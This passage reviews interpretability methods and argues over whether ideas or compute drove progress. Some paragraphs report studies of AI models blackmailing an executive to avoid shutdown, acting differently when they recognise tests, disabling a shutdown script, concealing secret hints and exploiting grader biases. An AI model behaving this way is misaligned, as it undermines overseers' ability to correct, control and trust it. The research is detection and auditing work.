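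Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. It builds on the 2021 framework's equation for the attention score between two positions, xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ. If both streams are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, so 100 features at each position produce 10,000 terms for a single head.

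Error nodes leave another gap because they have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace the computation back past them. When the team gave Claude a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace why Claude refused.

Knowledge Atlas, a site with notes on research papers, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight. The 50% agreement on the next token is a separate measure that doesn't depend on human understanding. Anthropic estimated that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, while a current model's reasoning may run to thousands of words.

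Software has since automated part of the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that generates and displays attribution graphs for open models and lets users change features to test them. The library automates the calculation and makes the tests easier, but people still have to interpret the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues had tried to group features automatically but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed, and they trusted labels written by people more than automated ones. The scarce input for circuit tracing may therefore be the time of trained analysts, rather than ideas or processors.

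### Better design or more features

"Circuit Tracing" attributes the biggest improvement in its graphs to replacing ordinary transcoders, which handle one layer each, with cross-layer ones. The method still needed a large transcoder, and adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns. In one pair of example graphs, with 10 million features in both designs, the cross-layer version traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens, compared with 37% for the ordinary version.

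That comparison makes the cross-layer transcoder look better than it is, because it has many more weights for the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, it did better on some measures and about equally well on others. Its clearer advantage is shorter graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But it also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other, so the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism if the real model contains that loop.

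The training cost depends heavily on the size of the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the requirements for two open Gemma 2 models:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Time on one H100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 hours |
| 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 hours |

A model 4.5 times as large takes about 18 times as much compute, because the number of features and the amount of data grow with model size. A university group could do the first of these runs.

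Extra compute did not solve every problem. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features as the largest one for the 18-layer model, yet it left 21.7% of the MLP output unexplained, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The team also wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during". No feature was active on all of them, and concepts split into less general features as the transcoder grew.

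Scale also did not make the local replacement model behave more like the real model. When the team changed a feature in both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over the following layers, and the local model's estimates of the effects' strength were less accurate with larger dictionaries.

As in earlier episodes, parts of the method existed before it succeeded. Dunefsky and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues, had already used transcoders to compute graphs for single prompts, and the frozen attention weights come from the 2021 framework. Ameisen and colleagues added features shared across layers, error nodes and better pruning. Working at larger scale then produced enough features to apply the method to a commercial model.

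Later evidence makes it less clear that the compute-intensive transcoder is necessary. In the 2025 comparison, both kinds of transcoder did much better than ordinary neurons, but the team still expected graphs of neurons to be informative. In 2026, Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits without using a dictionary, which supports that expectation.

### Simplifying the network itself

Circuit tracing analyzes a substitute for a finished model. The weight-sparse transformers that OpenAI published in November 2025 can be analyzed directly, because training forces most of their weights to be zero.

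Weight sparsity limits the connections in a model, which leaves fewer routes to trace. Suppose a neuron reads a stream with 1,000 dimensions. In an ordinary model it has 1,000 incoming connections, and tracing such connections back three steps gives a billion possible routes. If only 1% of the weights can be nonzero, the neuron has ten connections and there are 1,000 routes. Earlier attempts such as SoLU discouraged a model from spreading its activations over many neurons. The conceptual choice here was to restrict the connections instead. Barez and colleagues classify weight sparsity as interpretability by design, together with methods that make features or attention sparse.

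Here, compute goes into building a model that is easier to explain rather than studying an existing one. The large compute requirement that Gao and colleagues acknowledged arises partly because standard processors are built for dense matrices and save little time when zeros are scattered through them. A larger sparse model could presumably recover some of the ability lost to sparsity, but most of its operations would multiply by zero. The resulting circuits would still describe the specially built model and not the one people use, and the replication mentioned earlier raises doubts about whether they are faithful even to that model.

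Parameter decomposition aims to write the weights of an ordinary trained model, rather than its activations, as a sum of simpler components, only a few of which matter for any given input. For example, a matrix that doubles the first number in a list and triples the second is the sum of one matrix that only doubles the first number and another that only triples the second. For the input (1, 0), the second component can be left out. Because the components are pieces of the model's own weights, they describe its computation directly. The approach rests on the conceptual choice to treat the weights as the thing to explain, and scale has contributed little so far. Ameisen and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that such methods had shown initial success only in small settings.

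### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a third kind of method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find which words an activation makes a model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, improves on the logit lens of 2020 and requires neither a dictionary nor a new model.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. The team calculated how the residual stream h_l at layer l affects the final stream, at the same position and at every later one, and averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

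J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

scores = W_U · norm(J_l · h_l)

W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case where J_l changes nothing. It works poorly in early layers because the model represents things differently there.

The averaging is the main new idea. A representation of France pushes the model towards "Paris" in a prompt that asks for a capital, and may push it towards "euro" in one about money. Averaging over many contexts should mostly remove these effects, leaving the representation's general tendency to make the model say "France". A related method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's output, but the team found that it tends to show the final answer early and miss the steps in between.

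The lens takes little compute. One backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer, so a model with a stream of 4,000 dimensions needs about 4,000 passes per prompt, or 4 million for 1,000 prompts. If the model has 9 billion parameters and each prompt is assumed to have 100 tokens, those passes take roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. This is about a thousandth of the estimate for a cross-layer transcoder on a model of the same size, although longer prompts would narrow the gap. A developer reproduced the method on a single Apple computer, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, in *JLence*, an unreviewed code project.

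Hardware therefore does not explain why nobody published the lens earlier. Hernandez and colleagues had already averaged Jacobians over a few examples to study single relations, such as that between a musician and an instrument. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. Scale contributed by producing the models under study. In one of their main tests, described below, the intervention succeeded on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

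### Unspoken words

In that test, the model had to work out an intermediate fact that it never stated. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the team swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

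The team gave the name J-space to the part of an activation that a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can account for. It never made up more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but it had an outsized effect on reasoning. To test this without relying on the lens, the team built a separate probe for each intermediate fact in 90 prompts and split each probe into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping only the first part, about 10–15% of the probe's variance, changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the team also kept the J-space from changing in response.

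Much of what a model does doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest word directions across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification.

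Dictionaries had not shown this division because an SAE lists millions of features without marking which ones the model can report or use flexibly in reasoning. Only a small fraction of SAE features aligned with the J-space, and those outside it mostly concerned grammar and other low-level bookkeeping. The team could have found the aligned features in an existing dictionary, but only with a criterion for picking them out. Dictionaries are still useful for checking the lens. MLPs in some layers amplified the best-aligned SAE features even more than the lens's own directions, which the team took as evidence that the lens only partially captures the underlying structure.

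The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and a more diffuse idea may not appear at all. When the team swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 with a stronger intervention. Failures were most common where the lens had barely detected the original concept, as with number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

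The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim only a similarity of function and take no position on subjective experience. *J-Space*, Hugging Face's explainer on the paper, agrees that the results do not settle that question.

The lens also revealed reasoning that matters for safety. In a fictional test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before Claude had written anything. Removing the directions for these words, along with related directions, reduced the share of runs in which Claude said it was being tested from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The team does not claim that all such reasoning passes through the J-space. If a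 model had practised a harmful behaviour until it was automatic, it might carry it out without the lens revealing anything.

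## Interpreters trained end to end, 2025 to 2026

Attribution graphs, dictionaries and the Jacobian lens all produce results that a person must interpret. A trained interpreter does that work too. It is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question, such as "What is the assistant thinking about?", and is trained to answer correctly. It learns how to decode the activations during training, so nobody has to design a method. If compute can replace ideas anywhere in interpretability, it should be here, because more training data ought to improve the interpreter without new insights.

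Pan and colleagues trained such an interpreter in 2024, mainly to answer questions about another model's instructions, and called the task LatentQA. Several teams have since trained interpreters on larger and more varied data.

### Sixteen concepts per token

In December 2025, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, described a two-part interpreter for Llama 3.1 8B. The team works at Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. The first part, the encoder, compresses an activation vector a:

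a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b_enc)

Each row of W_enc is a direction for one of 32,768 concepts. Like a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE), the encoder keeps only the largest values, here 16 per token, and W_emb turns them back into a vector a′. The system is trained to predict text from a′ rather than to reproduce the original activation a. The decoder, which makes this prediction, is a copy of Llama with a small number of extra trainable weights and has no access to a.

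Training has two stages:

1. Cut web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The prediction error trains both parts.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

The first stage needs no labels, so data is practically unlimited. The encoder never receives the question, so its list of concepts has to be useful for many questions.

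### Steinhardt's argument

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the Transluce team, recommends this approach for interpretability in general. He would choose a task that a system can do well only if it has learned something about a network's internals, train an assistant on that task with a lot of data, and build in a way for people to extract what the assistant has learned. He calls such systems scalable by design because they can use more compute and data in an obvious way, and he thinks this approach best fits the bitter lesson. Circuit tracing is less scalable in this sense, since people still have to interpret the graphs.

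Steinhardt values sparse features because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. He gives up the goal of listing a network's true features, so it matters less if dictionaries differ between training runs. He needs only a list that predicts behaviour and makes sense to a reader, and he would accept a more structured format such as logical formulas.

His argument shows that such a system can absorb more compute, but not how much better the explanations become.

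### What more training achieved

Huang, Choi and colleagues trained their system on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens, and the decoder's predictions improved steadily with more data. The concepts also became easier to interpret, according to a version of the explain-and-simulate score, but this improvement began to level off beyond 100 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues had used 80 times that many activation vectors in 2023.

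To find the cause of the plateau, the team trained ordinary SAEs on the same text. SAEs with 50 active features overtook the new encoder once the data exceeded 36 million tokens. The team then trained hybrid SAEs to preserve Llama's predictions instead of its activations, and these levelled off too. The plateau therefore seems to come from the training objective, which the team suspects may be too easy to satisfy. If so, more data will not remove the plateau, and researchers will need a better objective.

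Results on practical tasks gave more support to scaling. With only 16 concepts per token, the decoder began to recognise the most complicated of three jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information) at around 72 million tokens. It also began to reveal Llama's use of secret hints at about the same point. At 36 million tokens, it had shown neither ability.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained interpreters without a bottleneck on about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. The training tasks were answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts with a yes or no, and predicting the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations the oracle receives. Training on all three kinds of task gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

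That mixture was also larger than the others, so the team ran a control on Qwen3-8B. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, devoting 60% of them to predicting nearby tokens improved most scores. Expanding the same mixture to a million examples improved them further. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a shorter account of the work, claims that oracles improve "simply by scaling training data quantity and diversity". These are different inputs, since more compute makes it possible to train on more examples, but someone has to think of each new kind of task.

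Training an oracle took only 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for a model with 70 billion parameters. The Qwen3-8B figure is less than 1% of Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for a cross-layer transcoder on a model of similar size. Each oracle starts as a copy of a finished language model, so it inherits abilities that the model's developer already used compute to train.

The most direct comparison of ideas with data comes from Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They kept the amount of training fixed at 50 million tokens and changed the recipe. On their benchmark, AObench, a score of zero means chance:

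| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original recipe of Karvonen and colleagues | 0.244 |
| Same, with the target model's own reasoning in place of web text | 0.274 |
| Same as the original, with new questions and answers | 0.310 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

The complete recipe also supplies activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one and gives them more weight in the oracle's input. The extra layers make the input longer, so equal tokens do not mean exactly equal compute. The team designed both the benchmark and the new training data, which may favour its own recipe. It describes the capability gains as marginal. Usability improved more clearly, since the new oracle gave less vague answers and invented fewer details.

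Later recipes have not simply scaled up. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that uses activations from every layer and a mixture of four tasks, but only 22.6 million tokens of training. The recipe, including its small training budget, came from earlier work.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) removed the need for questions. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and another, the reconstructor, turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training rewards both models when the reconstructed activation matches the original.

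The match improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in steps added about the same amount. The finished systems explained 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Training the pair for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 processors, not counting the preparatory training.

The explanations also became more informative on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly, as on one test where accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. Their writing got worse, and the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly flat. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, but that extended training could make some auditing results worse.

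There is less evidence about model size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the interpreter for Claude Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tests, although it reconstructed activations less accurately than the interpreters for two smaller Claude models. The training budgets differed, and the team warns against treating this as a controlled comparison of model sizes.

### Dictionaries, probes and direct questions

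Trained interpreters are most useful when a model does not report what it is doing. Huang, Choi and colleagues asked Llama for very large prime numbers and included the answers in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. Interpreters that read its activations were much more likely to reveal the hint.

The version that did this best had its bottleneck removed at test time. Removing it also more than tripled the detection rate for the hardest jailbreak. The list of 16 concepts makes answers easier to check but leaves out information that the decoder could use. But the 16-concept version did best on a jailbreak disguised as a dream, recognising the harmful request half the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time.

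Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with concealed knowledge, including some trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles matched or beat earlier methods of reading activations on all four auditing tasks, and the best method of any kind on three. An oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. The earlier methods also needed a procedure tuned by hand for each task, whereas the oracle needed one question.

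SAEs did better in a different test, in which the Transluce team injected a known concept into Llama's activations. An SAE surfaced more relevant features on average than the team's own encoder did. The team's decoder was better than the alternatives at naming the injected concept, but the team concluded that SAEs may still provide the best dictionary.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that grade AI answers. AI agents equipped with the verbalizer, a trained interpreter, could identify this as the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the biases, whereas the SAE was trained on generic text.

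Linear probes still perform well when the question is known in advance. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle further on several narrow tasks, and it consistently failed to beat a simple probe. Kantamneni and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about SAEs in 2025.

### Answers that do not come from the activations

An interpreter can answer correctly without extracting any information about the reasoning of the model it is interpreting. If the text just before a token mentions modular arithmetic, the activation probably encodes those words. The interpreter can recover them and report that the model is "uncertain about modular arithmetic", which a reader could have guessed from the text. Researchers call this text inversion. The interpreter may also answer from its own general knowledge, or make something up.

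Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed tests to separate these possibilities, using the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released:

- **Same words, different states.** They gave a model a complete mathematics problem or one with a necessary measurement missing, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both. The oracle received activations from the same phrase in each condition and gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing.
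- **Text alone.** They asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were specific and correct. After they excluded cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.
- **Edited reasoning.** They changed the earlier reasoning but kept the tokens at the test point identical. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before that point.
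- **No activations.** They asked about subjects that Chinese models avoid, such as Tiananmen Square. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations at all, because training it had loosened its own censorship.

Despite these failures, some results suggest that oracles can read activations. When the team steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on invented biographies, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracle could not learn details such as the person's favourite food by recovering the prompt, but accuracy on such questions in the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with the full training mixture.

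Bauer and colleagues attribute some of the poor results to how people use the oracles. An oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for explaining why a model changed course when it was given only the last activation before the change, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. The higher score beat that of a language model given the whole text. They also found that using extra compute for repeated sampling can make the answers more reliable, though it leaves more questions unanswered. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Precision rose to 94.3% when they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, but the oracle then answered fewer than a fifth of the questions.

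Natural language autoencoders avoid leading questions, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out a related weakness. A sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, in an early result by Chalnev, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

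Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried using the reconstructor to catch false claims. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true. They had more success editing an explanation and testing whether the model's behavior changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbits in the explanation to mice, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the explanation had captured something the model used, though this method requires a separate experiment for each claim.

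### What people still have to choose

The training task has made more difference in these studies than one might expect from such an unglamorous part of the method. Bauer and colleagues created new questions by having a language model split the target's reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The answer had to be hard to guess from the text of the first part but plausibly present in the activations from that part. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, in its conference version, calls these requirements targetedness and solvability. People worked out that the old questions encouraged guessing, though a language model can write the new ones in bulk.

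More compute alone would have improved the autoencoders' reconstructions without keeping their explanations readable. In early runs without preparatory training, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

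In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective. Their system, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations an explanation could describe instead of predicting a single one. In three model families, this kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of false claims and bad writing. False claims grew under the standard method in their study but stayed flat in the Claude models, so the effect of longer training may depend on the model or on how researchers count such claims.

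Checking whether an answer is true is the least automated part. The Transluce team does this with the bottleneck, which lets people compare an answer with the concepts behind it. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. The description also mentioned full stops, so the agreement is weak evidence unless the concept is much less active on harmless requests.

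The second example is stronger. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such comparisons, and date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error. This confirms the explanation without relying on the decoder or its concept labels.

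*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead tests explanations on stories and marketplace scenes built from fixed templates, where the researchers can compute the true content of every activation. This method can check claims about what an activation contains. The paper explicitly leaves aside whether an explanation describes the computation that follows, which matters to someone asking why a model refused a request.

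## Insight or compute: two readings of the same history

Trained interpreters follow Sutton's recipe more closely than earlier interpretability methods did, yet Bauer and colleagues raised an oracle's score by almost 80% with the same number of training tokens, mainly by improving how they trained it. People who think ideas are scarce will point to those improvements, while people who trust compute will reply that they only gave a general learning method better material to learn from. Much of the history since 2021 is open to the same two readings.

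### The case for insight

The main argument for insight is that several advances did not have to wait for hardware. A laboratory could have trained the two-layer transformers of 2021 in 2018, and a laptop from 2012 could have run the toy models of superposition. Cunningham and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in under an hour on one graphics processor. On this view, scaling up helps only once researchers know what to scale. Larger efforts that lacked the right description, such as the BERT studies and OpenAI's 307,200 neuron labels, left the main questions open.

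Chris Olah's group at Anthropic worked on foundations first and scaling second. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the group's research as laying a foundation, mainly by trying to resolve superposition, and conceded in its abstract that this focus had often left the group's path to scaling "obscure". Less than five months later, with dictionary learning working on a small model, the group described much of what remained as an engineering and scaling problem. In 2024 it wanted far more efficient algorithms, and in 2025 its attribution graphs took hours of human effort per prompt. The limit the group reported changed about once a year, which is a reason to distrust any answer that names one scarce input for the whole period.

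Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, that finding the right basic objects often lets a field ask practical questions more sensibly, as the discovery of atoms did for other sciences. One of their examples is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Under the usual setup, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider. Theorists found a way to scale the settings with width that keeps the best rate nearly constant, so engineers can save compute on each wide model by tuning a narrow one and reusing the result.

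### The case for compute

Defenders of compute can accept that people had the ideas, because their claim is about which ideas lasted. The path expansion produced equations that a person had to read, and it was already hard to use on models with two layers. In a well-known 2022 study of "indirect object identification" (IOI), researchers worked out by hand how a language model predicts the right name to finish a sentence such as "Alice gave a snack to". The circuit they found contained more than two dozen attention heads, and they did not attempt to explain the MLPs.

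The methods that reached commercial models left more of the work to training. SAEs learned features for base64 without researchers specifying them. Weight-sparse training simplifies the network as it learns, and a trained interpreter even writes the explanation. In Sutton's terms, researchers began supplying a procedure for finding the explanation instead of its contents.

Aryaman Arora, who later led the 2026 study of neuron circuits, stated this view in an online post in December 2024. He thought useful explanations of language models might require only much more compute, used "in slightly clever ways" for automated interpretability, and no further progress in understanding the models. A system would search through many possible explanations and score each by how accurately it reconstructs the network's activations. He did not mind whether the highest-scoring explanation was the true one,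 provided that it explained the model's behaviour. Steinhardt's proposal to train interpretability assistants has a similar motivation.

If Arora is right, compute for search is the scarce input. But the search also needs a score that more searching won't exploit, and researchers have had trouble finding one. Features of random networks have received automated scores about as high as those of trained networks, and natural language autoencoders can reconstruct an activation well even when their descriptions of it contain false claims. Arora's later work supports both sides. His team chose neuron labels by generating 20 candidates and testing them, much as he had suggested, but its circuits became about 100 times smaller because the team looked at a different point inside the MLP.

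Barez and colleagues say automated interpretability assumes that manual analysis is the bottleneck. But they rate its scalability as only medium, and warn that one explainer's systematic mistakes can spread to every feature it labels. Human checking may then become the new bottleneck.

### Ambitious and pragmatic researchers

The best-known dispute within the field is about its goals, but it also bears on whether insight or compute is scarce. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 autoencoder and on weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the IOI circuit with circuits his team found in weight-sparse models. The IOI circuit's two dozen heads have 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 in total. The sparse models needed only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviours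 of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one.

Gao plans to start with an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, from which researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. This suggests that the scarce inputs are ideas and a willingness to accept less impressive results in return for more rigour. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests that Gao and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. Yet he also likes sparse training for a reason that Sutton might share. It takes extra training compute, but it lets researchers start with few preconceptions about what they will find.

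Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up on complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, then trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour on existing tests but had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction.

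In another case, the DeepMind team did not need access to the model's activations to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

Nanda and his colleagues write that the hard part is telling which ideas are good, which requires feedback. On this account, the main shortage is neither ideas nor compute. They give their own work on SAEs as a warning. In the six months after "Towards Monosemanticity", they improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but felt they had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable in general. They did not know what a lower error implied about what SAEs could do. The team had both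 a promising idea and a large company's hardware, so this is fairly good evidence that a shortage of either cannot explain all slow progress.

The two camps also judge research directions over different timescales. Nanda's team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. A commenter on Gao's post thought "promising" should mean that an approach could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Whether compute or ideas are scarce can depend on the timescale, which was also the issue in Nielsen's objection to Sutton's "ultimately".

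Nanda and his colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, but they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. A critic replied that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before those theories existed. That is probably true, but it does not help a laboratory decide which researchers should spend a decade on undirected work.

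### Failed ideas

A history of successes makes insight look more effective than it is, but some failures have also been published. Anthropic's SoLU models fell short, as did its other attempts to build models without superposition. Google DeepMind's team predicted that a classifier based on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly wrong.

Many more ideas that needed little compute must have failed without being reported. One commenter thanked Nanda for announcing his change of direction in public because "most people pivot quietly". Large computing projects are harder to hide than a failed week on one processor, and they often produce something worth releasing even when the results disappoint, as with OpenAI's neuron labels. The comparison between ideas and compute is therefore probably biased, because readers see a larger share of the disappointing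 large runs than of the disappointing ideas that needed little compute.

However, a high failure rate would not show that good ideas are plentiful. Suppose one idea in thirty works and a researcher needs two months to test each. Each success then takes an average of five years of skilled work, even if the successful experiment runs in an hour. Survivorship bias weakens the claim that hiring a few theorists reliably produces advances, but it has much less effect on the claim that good ideas are scarce.

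It is also hard to tell when an idea has failed. Barez and colleagues point out that in the 1990s researchers extracted finite-state machines, which are simple step-by-step procedures, from small recurrent networks. Modern work on circuits has a similar aim. In 2015, both those machines and the use of sparse coding to interpret language models might have looked like dead ends. Conjecture's first SAEs on a real language model also looked unsuccessful, probably because they were trained too little. Researchers with little compute may abandon ideas that would have worked with more, and those cases would be missing from the evidence for compute.

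### What counts as a breakthrough

The case for insight is circular if it defines a conceptual advance as a description that makes new questions answerable. Only successful ideas then qualify, so a list of advances will always show ideas coming before progress. The case for compute can be equally circular. An SAE looks like a general learning method now that it has worked, but people chose its central assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. Had it failed, it would be easy to describe that assumption as one more piece of human knowledge that held a system back.

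Adoption by people outside the field is a more independent test. Potts lists several interpretability findings that helped engineers build better systems. The discovery of induction heads led to improved state space models, an alternative to transformers, and the discovery of "register tokens" improved vision transformers. He also mentions a 2013 method that its inventors used to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. He says the list could be very long, but the examples he gives do not closely match the usual history of mechanistic interpretability, and they do not include superposition theory or SAEs.

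Judging progress by its usefulness for safety would produce yet another list. Nanda told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. Linear probes were popular well before the 2021 framework, and the field took up the new approach partly because probes didn't explain mechanisms. People who measure progress by explanation will see probes as a method the field outgrew, while those who measure it by how well harmful requests are detected may think the field spent several years returning to them.

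Some negative judgements don't depend on hindsight. The commenter who thanked Nanda had left interpretability out of a 2021 machine learning safety research agenda because of doubts about mechanistic interpretability. But an early doubt about usefulness, even a correct one, is little evidence of whether theory or compute would have improved the explanations.

Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature", the field's central concept, as an open problem, and they describe mechanistic interpretability as a largely qualitative science. Researchers scaled dictionaries to 34 million features without first agreeing on what a feature was. This weakens the strict version of the case for insight, which holds that the right description has to come first. An imperfect description was enough to start useful work, and the larger dictionaries then exposed some of its faults, such as feature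 splitting.

### Cheap experiments on expensive models

Many of the decisive experiments were cheap only because someone else had paid for the models. The Anthropic team studied networks with fifteen parameters because it had seen puzzling neurons in much larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt found that function vector heads were clearly distinct from induction heads only in models above a certain size. Trained interpreters start as copies of language models that have already been trained.

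The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a particularly clear case of progress that depended on more capable models. It steered the model by doing arithmetic on its activations, which researchers had known how to do for years. But according to Nanda and his colleagues, nobody had observed more than minor signs that models were aware of being tested before 2025, although people had long predicted it. Until then, the method had nothing to act on. Simon and colleagues also observe that separately trained networks seem to represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, and that only recent scaling revealed this.

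Much of the progress therefore required training compute, including progress that looks like pure insight. Whether training compute was the main constraint depends on who is deciding. AI companies train large models for commercial reasons anyway, so a funder of interpretability gets these models without paying for their training. More spending on training would mostly give that funder new things to explain. Ideas or analysis compute can still be scarcer for the funder, even though no amount of either would have produced the 2025 result on a 2019 model.

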